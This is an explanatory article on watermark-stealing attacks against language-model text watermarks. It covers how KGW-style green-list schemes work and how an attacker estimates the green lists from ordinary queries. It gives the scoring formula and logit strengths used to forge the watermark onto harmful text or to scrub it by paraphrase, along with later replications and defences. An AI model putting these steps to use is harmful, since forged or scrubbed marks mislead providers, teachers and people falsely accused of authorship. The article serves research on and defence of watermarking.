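# Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models: How the Attack Works and What It Means for Text Watermarks

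## How green-list watermarks work and what it means to forge or remove one

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich showed that anyone who can send ordinary queries to a watermarked language model can work out roughly which words its secret key favours. An attacker can then forge the watermark on text the model never wrote, or remove it from text the model did write. They reported that the queries cost less than $50 and that the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, against schemes that earlier work had considered safe.

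A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's provider adds to everything the model writes. Readers don't notice it, but someone with the right software can test a text for it to learn whether that model wrote it. Interest in watermarks grew quickly in 2023, when OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet pledged to watermark AI output. When Jovanović and colleagues wrote their paper, they knew of no language model in public use that watermarked its text. Google has since built a watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, into Gemini.

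### Planting the mark

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and a typical vocabulary has 50,000 or more. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, each proportional to e raised to the token's logit, and the software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Often dozens of tokens would serve equally well, and a reader who sees only the resulting text cannot tell whether something changed the probabilities.

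Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, built their scheme on that freedom. It began the family of watermarks that goes by the initials of its first three authors, KGW. When the provider keeps the key private, each step runs as follows:

1. The software takes the context, which in the simplest version is just the previous token, and feeds it together with the secret key into a hash function. The output looks random, but the same input always gives the same output.
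2. That output seeds a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary in two. A share γ (gamma) of the tokens goes on the green list and the rest on the red list.
3. The software adds a constant δ (delta) to the logit of every green token.
4. Softmax and the random draw proceed as usual.

Adding δ to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by e^δ. Jovanović and colleagues attacked watermarks with γ = 0.25 and δ = 4, which gives a factor of about 55. If the green tokens at a given step held a quarter of the probability before the change, they hold about 95% afterwards. With δ = 2, a common setting in the earlier papers, they would hold about 71%.

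The tilt matters much less where the model has only one sensible choice. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so much more probable than any other that the model usually picks it even when it is on the red list. This protects the quality of the text but weakens the watermark in predictable passages, such as computer code or text the model has memorised. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with a small open model (γ = 0.5, δ = 2), their detector caught 98.4% of them, and most of the passages it missed were predictable text.

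### Finding it again

Detection requires the key but not the model. The detector goes through the text, rebuilds the green list at every position and counts how many tokens are green. Someone who wrote without the key should land on green about γ of the time. The z-score measures how far the count lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (green count − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

where L is the number of tokens. Take a text of 400 tokens with γ = 0.25. Chance predicts 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √75, or about 8.7. A text with 160 green tokens therefore has a z-score of about 6.9.

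How high z must be depends on the false positive rate the provider will tolerate, meaning the share of ordinary, unwatermarked texts that the detector wrongly flags. For 1 in 1,000 the threshold is about 3.1, which in this example means 127 green tokens. The probability that chance alone would produce a z-score at least as high as the observed one is the p-value, 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The text of *Watermark Stealing* prints Φ(z). This is a slip: a z-score of 9.66 appears there with a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻²², which is what 1 − Φ(z) gives.)

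Strong watermarks are detectable in very little text. In an example from the original KGW paper, a 36-token passage contained 28 green tokens, where 9 would be expected by chance. The paper gives the odds of this as about 6 in 100 trillion.

These odds assume that each token is an independent trial, but real text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article about the former president gains a green token each time it uses his full name, even if a person wrote it. Detectors usually correct for this by counting each repeated sequence only once, as did the ones that Jovanović and colleagues attacked. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) also found that short texts needed a threshold closer to 4 to hold false positives to 1 in 1,000.

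### The versions under attack

*Watermark Stealing* covers five schemes, which differ mainly in what determines the green list. Two come from the original KGW paper and two from its follow-up. The fifth, Unigram, comes from *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) and uses a green list that doesn't depend on context.

| Scheme | Context | Rule |
|---|---|---|
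| KGW-Soft | 1 preceding token | Green tokens gain δ, as described above |
| KGW-Hard | 1 preceding token | The model may not use red tokens at all, which damages the text |
| Sum variant | 3 preceding tokens | The sum of their hashes seeds the list |
| SelfHash | 3 preceding tokens and the candidate itself | The smallest of the four hashes helps seed the list |
| Unigram | None | The key alone fixes one green list for all text |

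SelfHash is the paper's main target, because the follow-up study had recommended it as the best compromise between text quality and robustness. Write H for the hash of a token, ξ for the secret key, T for the candidate next token and T₁, T₂, T₃ for the three tokens before it. The seed is

min{H(T₁), H(T₂), H(T₃), H(T)} · ξ · H(T)

The candidate appears in its own seed, so there is no single green list at a given step. The software has to take each candidate in turn, build the list that this candidate's seed produces, and check whether the candidate is on it. Only then does the candidate receive its δ. Doing this for a whole vocabulary would be slow, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues checked only the 40 highest-scoring candidates. (They count the candidate as part of the context and call the scheme's width four; Jovanović and colleagues call the same scheme's width three.)

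### Two ways to defeat a watermark

Spoofing means producing text, without knowing the key, that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. An attacker could harm the provider by publishing abusive text that the detector attributes to it, and enough such forgeries would make a positive result worthless to everybody. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that people can also be falsely accused of plagiarism when a detector flags human writing. Some watermarks encode which customer requested a text, and Jovanović and colleagues note that a forger could use these to incriminate a particular person.

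Scrubbing is the opposite of forging. The attacker rewrites watermarked text so that the detector no longer finds the watermark, while keeping the meaning. This harms anyone relying on the detector, such as a teacher checking essays or a website trying to keep out machine-written reviews. Attackers usually use another language model to paraphrase the text.

Paraphrasing often fails to remove the watermark from a long text, because a paraphrase nearly always keeps some phrases of the original, and even a small surplus of green tokens becomes detectable over enough text. If a rewrite brings the green share down to 30%, where chance predicts 25%, the z-score formula still puts the text over the 1-in-1,000 threshold at about 720 tokens. In their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked volunteers to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the mark, and could still usually detect it after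 about 800 tokens, even at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Shorter texts are easier to scrub. Sadasivan and colleagues ran passages of about 300 tokens repeatedly through a paraphrasing model, and detection fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1 in 100. Both results are consistent with the formula, and by early 2024 KGW watermarks looked safe from scrubbing in long texts.

### The supposed trade-off

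Spoofing requires some knowledge of the green lists, and the obvious way to get it is to count how often words follow one another in the model's output. Words that follow "the" more often than expected are probably green after "the". The original KGW paper describes this attack. Tabulating every list by brute force would take |V|^(1+h) tokens, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h is the number of context tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for one context token and more than 6 × 10¹⁸ for three. Kirchenbauer and colleagues thought that an attacker could conceivably recover at least part of the lists with one context token, but that the method would fail for long contexts.

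A longer context also has a drawback. If five preceding tokens determine each green list, then replacing one word scrambles the lists at the next five positions, so a light edit does as much damage as a heavy one. The paper called this attack amplification and advised a context of only two or three tokens for the plain scheme. This led to the belief that a designer has to choose between a short context, which makes the watermark harder to scrub but easier to spoof, and a long one, which does the reverse. Other groups accepted this. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gave it as the reason to derive the watermark from the meaning of the text instead of from preceding tokens.

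SelfHash seemed to avoid most of the fragility of a long context because its formula takes a minimum. In the Sum variant, replacing any one of the three context tokens changes the sum and with it the list. A minimum changes only if the edit removes the token with the smallest hash or adds one with an even smaller hash. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a minimum over four context tokens, where deleting two leaves the hash unchanged half the time. In their tests, after GPT-3.5 paraphrased the texts, sum-based schemes with wide contexts lost much of their detectability, while minimum-based ones kept it. SelfHash survived paraphrasing better than even the original one-token scheme, with equally varied text. It appeared to combine the secrecy of a long context with the robustness of a short one. But taking a minimum also means that a single token often decides the list, and Jovanović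 and colleagues later used this in part of their attack.

Zhao and colleagues' Unigram watermark uses a fixed green list, which they proved withstands twice as many edits as one-token KGW. They conceded that a fixed list is easier to learn, but argued that a meaningful attack would still be surprisingly difficult. To test this, they collected 0.7 million tokens from a watermarked model and marked as green every word that was at least as frequent there as in human writing. They then swapped the supposed green words for red synonyms from a dictionary. The detector's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random watermarked text above a random ordinary one, fell only from 1.00 to about 0.93, and the swaps badly damaged the prose. This is weak support for their argument, because synonym swapping is a crude way to use a stolen list and they did not try to use the list to forge watermarked text.

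### A forgery written by hand

Sadasivan and colleagues had already forged a KGW watermark in 2023, using the version that is easiest to forge, which has one token of context. They queried a small watermarked model, OPT-1.3B, a million times and counted how often each of 181 common English words followed each of the others. Nonsense prompts made of those words kept the model's answers within the set. From the counts they estimated a green list for each word, and they built a tool that showed a human writer which words were probably green next.

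The passage they print as proof is a little over a hundred words of grammatical but very repetitive advice about doing the first thing well. Green tokens made up 42.6% of it, giving a z-score of 4.36, so the forgery narrowly passed the threshold of 4. A person had to write it word by word from a tiny vocabulary. Jovanović and colleagues add that the querying method does not work on models tuned to follow instructions, such as chatbots.

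Later work no longer relied on a human writer. Gu and colleagues, for example, trained a second model on watermarked output until it reproduced the pattern. But nobody had forged SelfHash under realistic conditions, with a chatbot as the target, a strict detector and readable text that answers a given prompt. Counting word pairs would not be enough, because with three tokens of context most combinations appear too rarely for the counts to be useful.

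## How the attack learns the watermark's rules from ordinary queries

To attack SelfHash, Jovanović and colleagues still count which tokens follow which, but they compare watermarked text with ordinary text and use shorter contexts when they have too little data on longer ones. This produces a function that scores a candidate next token from 0 to 1, given the previous three tokens. The higher the score, the more confident the attacker can be that the candidate is green.

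### What the attacker has to work with

The model's owner runs a watermarked chatbot behind an API, the interface through which customers' programs send prompts. The attacker can send prompts and read the complete responses, but can't see the logits or probabilities behind them. The attacker knows that there is a watermark and how it works, including its parameters, but doesn't have the key. The attacker also needs an auxiliary model, which anyone can download.

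Jovanović and colleagues vary two other conditions. One is access to the detector, which the owner either keeps private or lets the attacker query with any text for a yes or no. They considered open access somewhat realistic because Google DeepMind had announced a similar checking service for its image and music generators. They left out detectors that return the z-score itself, because an attacker could learn the green lists directly by swapping one token and seeing whether the score rises.

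The other condition is whether the attacker has base responses, meaning text from the same model without the watermark. These exist if somebody collected the model's output before the owner turned on the watermark, as people have done for ChatGPT and Claude. Without them, the attacker has to use the auxiliary model's answers to the same prompts instead.

The main tests assume that the detector is private and that the attacker has no base responses, meaning text the model produced without the watermark. Any paying customer can meet these conditions, so an attack that succeeds under them needs no special access.

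### Would a real attacker know the scheme?

The standard assumption in cryptography, called Kerckhoffs' principle, is that an attacker knows everything except the key. An owner can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked design, so a design should be safe even when it is public. This is a good rule for judging a watermark, but it isn't evidence of what real attackers know.

In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested how much an outsider can find out about a model's watermark. (Three of the four authors also wrote *Watermark Stealing*.) For green-list watermarks, they asked a model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence began with a phrase such as "I bought", followed by one digit repeated enough times to fill the watermark's whole context. Changing the digit therefore changes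 the green list, but changing the opening phrase does not. If how often the model picks each fruit shifts with the digit, and shifts the same way after every opening phrase, the model is probably watermarked.

On seven open models, the median result was positive only for those with a green-list watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues estimated that the test costs under $3. The same test, along with two others for different watermark families, found no evidence of a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) describes another method, which uses pairs of prompts that a model would normally answer similarly and checks whether a change of watermark key shifts both sets of answers in the same way. No test is needed if the provider openly watermarks its output, as Anthropic has done with Claude since 2 August 2026, according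 to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it*.

The details of the scheme are harder to get. Gloaguen and colleagues could estimate δ from the answers they already had, but they did not find a way to estimate γ. Finding the number of context tokens took another 5,000 queries for simple schemes and 50,000 for a reliable estimate on SelfHash. The SelfHash figure is more than the 30,000 queries used for the theft, although the answers to these queries are only a few words long.

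The missing γ matters little because the stealing algorithm uses neither γ nor δ. It does use the context length and, for SelfHash, the fact that the scheme takes a minimum. Gloaguen and colleagues offer no estimator for this minimum rule. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to the original attack because an attacker usually won't know how the scheme combines its context tokens. Their version keeps the scoring formula but computes a separate score for every subset of context positions and chooses among them at each step of generation. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for the watermark's type and context length, but weaker for the exact rule.

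### From counts to scores

The attacker first sends the prompts, which in the main tests ask the model to continue news text, and splits the responses into tokens. The attacker may not know the owner's tokenizer, so they use the auxiliary model's.

Every run of four consecutive tokens updates eight counts, one for the fourth token paired with each subset of the three tokens before it. These subsets are all three tokens, the three possible pairs, the three single tokens and the empty context. The algorithm ignores the order of tokens within a context because the minimum or sum that the watermark computes from them is the same in any order. "The old harbour" and "harbour the old" therefore lead to the same green list and can share a count.

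The attacker does the same for the base text. For any token T and any context, this gives two estimated probabilities, p_w in watermarked text and p_b in base text. The score depends on their ratio, r = p_w / p_b:

s(T, context) = min(r, c) / c if r ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

Jovanović and colleagues set c to 2, so any ratio of 2 or more scores 1. If a token follows a context with a frequency of 0.06 in watermarked text and 0.04 in base text, the ratio is 1.5 and the score is 0.75.

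This should work when the counts are good. Suppose green tokens would normally hold a quarter of the probability at some step. With δ = 4, the watermark makes each green token about 3.8 times as likely as before and each red token about one-fourteenth as likely. The first ratio is well above the cap and the second is far below 1, so green tokens score 1 and red tokens score 0.

The cap limits the effect of unreliable counts. A rare token that happens to appear once in the base text and ten times in the watermarked text has a ratio of about 10, which may be due to chance. The choice of c = 2 came from preliminary experiments, and a later check suggested that it was slightly too cautious. On a set of writing prompts, c = 4 raised the share of successful forgeries from 82% to 90%, while c = 20 lowered it to 76%.

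Oddly, the score jumps from 0 to 0.5 when the ratio reaches 1. A token that is equally common in both kinds of text therefore gets half the maximum score, although nothing suggests that it is green.

A more serious worry is that the base responses may come from a different model. The ratio then also picks up differences in style, and a word that the owner's model uses more often will look green. Jovanović and colleagues found that using a different model made no notable difference to the attacks. This is plausible because stylistic preferences are unrelated to the green lists and usually much smaller than the effect of a strong watermark. They could matter more when δ is small.

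### Too many contexts

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 21 trillion unordered sets of three. In the main tests, 30,000 responses of at most 800 tokens each gave the attacker no more than 24 million observations. Common phrases recur often enough to count, but the attacker will have seen most of the contexts in new writing at most once.

The algorithm therefore sets any score based on very few occurrences to 0. Jovanović and colleagues note that such a zero reflects a lack of evidence and doesn't imply that the token is red. The algorithm still treats it like any other zero, so a green token with too few occurrences gets no boost.

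On its own, this would leave the attacker with no evidence most of the time. The smaller contexts supply the missing evidence, because in SelfHash only the candidate and the token with the smallest hash affect the candidate's colour. If "harbour" has the smallest hash in "the old harbour", a candidate's colour depends only on "harbour" and the candidate. The colour will be the same in every other phrase where "harbour" has the smallest hash, so the attacker can pool all of those phrases.

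"Harbour" won't have the smallest hash every time it appears, which weakens the signal. Suppose it does in half of its appearances. In the other half, another token determines which candidates are green, and a given candidate will be green about a quarter of the time, so on average its probability doesn't change. Under the settings above, a candidate that is green after "harbour" would have an overall ratio of about 2.4, and a red one about 0.5, which are still easy to tell apart. Tokens with smaller hashes determine this more often, so their scores are the most informative.

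The attacker still has to work out which of the three context tokens has the smallest hash, which the algorithm infers from the scores. It collects the scores of every token in the vocabulary into one vector for the context "harbour", another for "old", and a third for the two together. It then compares the vectors by cosine similarity, which for scores like these runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern. If "harbour" has the smaller hash, "old" never determines the list when both are present, so the scores for the pair should be more similar to those for "harbour". The algorithm makes this comparison for all three pairs. If the comparisons indicate that one token has a smaller hash than both of the others, the algorithm treats it as T_min, the token that determines the list.

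The candidate itself can also have the smallest hash. Its colour then depends only on itself and the key, and if it is green, it will be more common in watermarked text whatever precedes it. The score for the empty context measures this increase.

The final score is a weighted average of the three:

s* = [s(T, {T₁, T₂, T₃}) + 0.5 · s(T, {T_min}) + 0.25 · s(T, { })] / 1.75

Jovanović and colleagues chose the weights by hand and used them in all their SelfHash experiments. For other schemes, they drop the scores that don't apply. Unigram has a single green list, so the attacker needs only the score for the empty context. In the Sum variant, every context token affects the list, so the attacker can use only the score for the full context and again faces a shortage of data.

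### One token, step by step

Take the token from before, with frequencies of 0.06 and 0.04, and suppose that these are its frequencies after T_min. Its score for that context is 0.75. The attacker has hardly ever seen the full three-token context, so that score is 0. Overall the token is equally common in both kinds of text, so the score for the empty context is 0.5. The combined score is

(0 + 0.5 · 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.5) / 1.75 = 0.5 / 1.75 ≈ 0.29

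To use the score, the attacker runs the auxiliary model and changes its logits before each token, much as the owner does when planting the real watermark:

new logit = old logit + strength · s*

Jovanović and colleagues generally set the strength to 7.5. This adds about 2.1 to the token's logit and multiplies its odds relative to a token that scores 0 by about 8.5. If the attacker had good data on the full context and the full-context score were 1, the combined score would be 0.86 and the odds would be multiplied by about 620. The real watermark multiplies a green token's odds by 55, so the attacker boosts a token more than the watermark does when the evidence is good and less when it is thin.

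A token that would complete a repeated sequence usually adds nothing to the detector's green count and only makes the text longer, so the forger also divides that token's logit by 1.6 before adding the score.

### From stolen scores to both attacks

When the strength is positive, the attack is spoofing. The auxiliary model answers the attacker's prompts but tends to choose words from the green lists of the separate, watermarked model. The attacker can also use a paraphrasing model to add the watermark while rewording an existing text.

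The same formula scrubs the watermark when the strength is negative. The attacker gives watermarked text to a paraphrasing model and lowers the logits of tokens that are probably green. At a strength of −7.5, the token in the example would become about 8.5 times less likely relative to a token that scores 0. Neither scrubbing nor forging needs further queries to the watermarked model. In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared what five stealing attacks require and found that only the attack of Jovanović and colleagues could forge text without live queries, the original prompt or the model's token probabilities.

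Wu and Chandrasekaran (2024) explain in *Bypassing LLM Watermarks with Color-Aware Substitutions* that an ordinary paraphrase only dilutes the watermark, which leaves long texts detectable. Someone who knows the colours can remove the watermark more effectively by deliberately choosing red words to bring the green share below γ. Longer texts are then even less likely to be detected.

Their own attack, developed at the same time, finds a word's colour by asking the watermarked model to write a long random string of two phrases, such as "kernel includes" and "kernel contains", and counting which one comes up more. If the difference is statistically significant, the more frequent phrase ends in a green word, and the attacker can swap that word for the red one. This requires no auxiliary chatbot and no knowledge of γ or δ, but it needs new queries for each word it tests, and it only removes watermarks.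 *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which was also independent work, describes attacks that don't estimate the green lists. In one, GPT-4 changed fewer than three words of a genuine watermarked passage to make it false, and 94% of the results still had a z-score above 4. Another uses a detector that returns scores, the case that Jovanović and colleagues excluded. The attacker tries several candidates for each token and favours those that raise the score. This forged a KGW watermark 98% of the time, with about three detector queries per token.

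## What the experiments found and how later studies tested them

Jovanović and colleagues ran both the watermarked service and the attacker. The service used instruction-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The attacker used Mistral-7B, Llama 2 7B or one of two sizes of Google's Gemma. The 30,000 queries would have cost about $42 at ChatGPT's API prices in January 2024.

The spoofing tests covered more than the news text used in the queries, with 100 prompts each for creative writing, book reports, fake news articles and harmful questions. The attacker made five attempts at each prompt, and the forgeries averaged about 450 tokens. A forgery counted as a success only if the detector flagged it as watermarked and GPT-4 rated it at least 6.5 out of 10, averaged over style, consistency and accuracy. Without the second condition, an attacker could succeed with nonsense made of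 green tokens.

### Forging SelfHash

With Mistral-7B as the attacker's model, 80 to 86% of the forgeries in the main table succeeded at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and 64 to 79% succeeded at 1 in a million. The success rate was highest for fake news, the task closest to the attacker's queries, at 96 to 97% with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

Success rates for the other attacker models ranged from 55 to 95% in the main table. The lowest rate came from Gemma 2B writing book reports, and it stayed at 55% under the stricter detector. Those forgeries carried very strong watermarks, so nearly all of the failures must have been due to bad writing.

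Forging the watermark was no harder with harmful prompts. The 13-billion-parameter Llama refused every harmful question, but Mistral-7B refused only 4% of them, and 83 to 87% of its forgeries succeeded. An attacker can therefore learn the watermark from harmless news stories and put it on text that the owner's model would have refused to write. The attack also worked on existing text. When DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, used the stolen scores to reword passages, at least 74% of the results passed as watermarked.

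The attack also succeeded 73 to 85% of the time on four other secret keys, with only 10,000 queries each, so luck with one key doesn't explain the results. Queries beyond roughly that number stopped helping, which would bring the cost down to about $14. When Jovanović and colleagues removed the scores for smaller contexts from the algorithm, success fell from around 80% to below 50%, even with all 30,000 responses.

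An attacker with access to a detector that answers yes or no succeeded at forgery on 98 to 100% of prompts by writing five texts per prompt and keeping the best one that passed. Jovanović and colleagues also tried to pick the best text without a detector, but this didn't help consistently.

### Removing the mark from long texts

To test scrubbing, the researchers had the watermarked models write responses averaging more than 1,000 tokens, because DIPPER can already remove most watermarks from texts under 400 tokens. A paraphrase counted as a success if the detector missed it at the 1-in-1,000 threshold and it scored at least 0.7 on an automatic measure of how similar its meaning was to the original's.

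On SelfHash, DIPPER succeeded 0 to 3% of the time alone and 76 to 90% of the time with the stolen scores. The attacks without stolen scores all did far worse than that, with ChatGPT succeeding 16 to 20% of the time and five consecutive rounds of DIPPER 12 to 32%. The stolen scores also raised the success rate of PEGASUS, an older paraphraser, from 4–15% to 40–84%.

One printed example, a story about a playground game, has a z-score of 29.9. DIPPER's paraphrase still has a z-score of 6.9, far above the threshold, while the version scrubbed with the stolen scores falls to 0.84. The scrubbed version also changes the story slightly, since neither army tires in it, whereas the children begin to tire in the original.

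The similarity check is more lenient than the GPT-4 check on forgeries because it doesn't measure how well the paraphrase reads. PEGASUS's successful paraphrases, for example, had an average perplexity of 42 to 53 with the stolen scores, against 6 to 9 for DIPPER's. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts a text, and fluent prose usually scores low. The scrubbing figures therefore show that the attack removes the mark and keeps most of the meaning, but they are weaker evidence that the result reads well enough to hand in.

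### Does the trade-off fail?

Jovanović and colleagues conclude that resistance to spoofing and resistance to scrubbing are not at odds, contrary to what earlier work had assumed. The figures below are from tests that use Mistral-7B to forge text and DIPPER to scrub it, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The researchers left KGW-Hard out of the scrubbing tests because it couldn't reliably produce good text to scrub.

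| Scheme | Forgery succeeds | DIPPER alone scrubs | DIPPER with stolen scores scrubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 79–85% | 1–11% | 66–94% |
| KGW-Hard | 89–97% | not tested | not tested |
| KGW-Soft | 82–96% | 26–38% | 77–85% |
| SelfHash | 81–87% | 0–3% | 76–90% |
| Sum variant | 54–77% | 71–92% | 96–98% |

The results for Unigram, KGW-Soft and SelfHash support the conclusion. These schemes were supposed to be easier to forge in exchange for being harder to scrub, but an attacker who has stolen their rules can both forge and scrub the watermarks. The Unigram result also counters the argument by Zhao and colleagues that a fixed green list would be surprisingly hard to exploit.

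The Sum variant fits much better with the old view that watermarks that are harder to forge are easier to scrub. It is the hardest of the five to forge, and forgery succeeded less often with the other three attacker models (22 to 58% of the time) than with Mistral-7B. The Sum variant is also the easiest to scrub, since DIPPER usually removes it without using any stolen information about the watermark. The trade-off predicts both results for a scheme in which all three context tokens matter. Part of the difference in forgery success may come from the attack, which was designed around SelfHash and can use only one of its three scores on the Sum variant.

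The trade-off between resisting forgery and resisting scrubbing therefore holds in part. Making the list depend on more tokens still gives some protection against forgery and still makes the watermark easier to scrub. But a short context no longer protects against scrubbing once an attacker has paid for the queries needed to steal the watermark.

### What the experiments leave open

The tests used two small versions of Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The "API" was a model on the researchers' own machines, so nobody was checking for suspicious customers or changing the key during the attack. The watermark was also strong. With a weaker setting of δ = 2, a green token at the typical step described earlier would become only about 2.8 times as likely, and a red one would keep about two-fifths of its probability, so the attacker would need more data to tell them apart.

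GPT-4's grades may also be unreliable. It gave 9 out of 10 to a forged email asking the city of Berkeley for a refund for a boring basketball camp, even though a stray fragment about the budget follows the signature. It also gave full marks for accuracy to a forged essay suggesting that Netflix might invest in its physical storefronts, which the DVD-by-mail business did not have. Jovanović and colleagues suspect that the grades were too low on harmful prompts, because the harmful content also lowered GPT-4's marks for style and accuracy.

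In MIT Technology Review's *It’s easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text*, Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland, a co-author of the 2023 paper with the handwritten forgery, said the findings confirmed that the known weaknesses extend to the most advanced chatbots in use, and urged caution about deploying such detectors on a large scale. His caution is fair, but the experiments didn't include the most advanced chatbots of early 2024. Jovanović told the magazine that watermarks were still the most promising way to detect AI-generated text, though not yet ready for wide use: "If it’s better than nothing, it is still useful."

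### Later tests on weaker watermarks

Two groups have since run the attack against KGW watermarks with δ = 2, and it did much worse.

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared the original attack with Adaptive Stealing, their version that chooses among subsets of context positions at each step. Both attacks learned from 10,000 texts by OPT-2.7B or Llama 3 8B, then forged 200-token passages. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector flagged 6 to 19% of the original attack's forgeries as watermarked, compared with 36 to 48% for Adaptive Stealing. Adaptive Stealing needed about 2,000 texts to match the original attack's results with 10,000.

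The comparison puts the original attack at a disadvantage, though. The watermark depended on only one preceding token, but Zhang and colleagues ran the original attack using only its score for all three context tokens, because they had found that its other two scores made the results worse. Jovanović and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the scheme and would therefore use the score for the one relevant token. When Zhang and colleagues used that score, the AUC rose above 0.99 (0.5 is chance). The comparison is better evidence of how much the original attack depends on knowing the rule than of how well it works for an attacker who knows it.

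The attacker's choice of model mattered just as much. The default attacker model was Qwen2.5-7B, which splits text into tokens differently from the watermarked models. When the attacker's model shared the watermarked model's vocabulary, the detector flagged 59 to 89% of the original attack's forgeries. This is puzzling because Gemma 7B forged Llama's watermark very well in the 2024 experiments despite having a different vocabulary. Perhaps the stronger watermark and three times as many texts in those experiments made up for the mismatch, but nobody has tested this directly.

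Zhang and colleagues considered SelfHash too slow to deploy, so they didn't test it. In their implementation, SelfHash took more than 300 seconds to generate 200 tokens, compared with under 10 seconds for ordinary KGW. If providers agree that it is too slow, few of them would use the scheme that was the main target of the 2024 paper.

*MarkSec*, the September 2026 comparison of stealing attacks, reports the worst result for the original method. Li and colleagues gave the method 30,000 texts and used it to try to forge four KGW watermarks, which used one or three tokens of context, on Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors accepted 0 to 1% of the forgeries, and none of those passed the quality check. With DE-MARK, an attack that also needs the model's token probabilities, the same detectors accepted 98 to 100% of the forgeries, and 47 to 64% also passed the quality check.

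These watermarks were faint, and the detector recognised only 64 to 75% of the genuine watermarked texts in the same runs. But faintness can't fully explain the original attack's failure, because DE-MARK forged the same watermarks almost every time. The original attack's texts averaged about 2 out of 5 for quality, so the stolen scores were distorting the writing without adding the watermark. It seems more likely that the scores failed to transfer than that the attack was slightly too weak. Either way, the 80% figure from 2024 may not hold for a new model and watermark setting.

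Scrubbing held up better in *MarkSec*, where the stolen scores removed 75 to 88% of detectable watermarks, but only 41 to 53% of all attempts both removed the mark and passed the quality check. Plain DIPPER achieved both in 59 to 80% of attempts. This is compatible with the findings of Jovanović and colleagues, who chose long texts with a strong watermark because ordinary paraphrasing fails on them, whereas several of the rewriting tools in *MarkSec* could write no more than 200 or 256 new tokens. When an ordinary paraphrase is enough to remove the watermark, stealing it first only makes the prose worse.

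Zhang and colleagues found that stolen scores did improve on DIPPER, although they applied no quality check. On KGW, DIPPER alone left a detection AUC of 0.75–0.80, the original attack lowered it to 0.61–0.72, and Adaptive Stealing lowered it to 0.37–0.50. A value well below 0.5 means the scrubbed text has fewer green tokens than ordinary writing, a deficit that a provider could in principle also look for.

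### Changing the key

One defence is to use several secret keys and pick one at random for each response, so that the attacker learns from a mixture. Jovanović and colleagues tried this on SelfHash with two, three and four keys, and forgery still succeeded 68 to 81% of the time. With four keys the attacker had only about 7,500 responses per key, but the earlier results suggest that this is nearly enough. They also suspect that the evidence for different keys usually involves different phrases, so it seldom conflicts.

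Using more keys creates other problems. If the software switches between two keys at every token and the detector accepts a token that is green under either, 44% of the tokens in ordinary text count as green when γ is 0.25. Pang and colleagues found that switching keys at every response makes scrubbing easier once there are more than a few keys, because averaging over many keys reveals the model's unwatermarked probabilities. Jovanović and colleagues concluded that multiple keys were not yet a viable defence.

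Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, got a very different result by changing the detector. The provider still picks one key per response, but accepts a text as genuine only if the detector finds a watermark for exactly one key. A forger who has learned from text made with a mixture of keys tends to produce text with watermarks for several of them, which the detector rejects. With four keys and the same γ and δ as in the 2024 paper, the success rate for forging harmful text fell from as much as 87% to as little as 1%.

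The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than that. Suppose each of r keys detects the forgery independently with probability p. The chance that exactly one does is

r · p · (1 − p)^(r−1)

which is largest when p = 1/r. For four keys the maximum is 0.75³, or 42%, and however many keys the provider adds, it never falls below about 37%. The bound doesn't depend on how many responses the attacker collects. It does require the independence, and it fails if the attacker can sort the responses by key. The rule could also misfire on honest users: a document that combines long passages from two responses may trigger two keys and look forged.

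### Watermarks and tests built to expose forgery

*DualGuard* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a watermark designed mainly against the other kind of forgery, in which someone edits a few words of a genuine response to make it harmful. A small neural network derives two watermarks from the meaning of the preceding text. They agree when the text is benign and diverge when it is malicious, so a malicious edit leaves a mismatch that the detector can find.

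They also tested DualGuard against an attacker who learns from the model's output. The attacker's success rate rose from 3% with 10,000 tokens of output to 24.5% with 1 million and 26.5% with 2 million. These results are encouraging, but Jovanović and colleagues allowed their attacker up to 24 million tokens, and the DualGuard researchers reported no results for other watermarks under the same attack. DualGuard also makes generation about 55% slower.

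A provider can instead keep its existing watermark and examine suspicious texts more closely. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), from the same ETH Zurich group, describes how to detect forgeries using gaps in the forger's knowledge. A forger can deliberately favour green tokens only where the preceding context appeared in the stolen data. The real watermark uses the key, so it works equally well after common and rare phrases. Green tokens in a forgery should therefore cluster in phrases that the attacker is likely to have seen.

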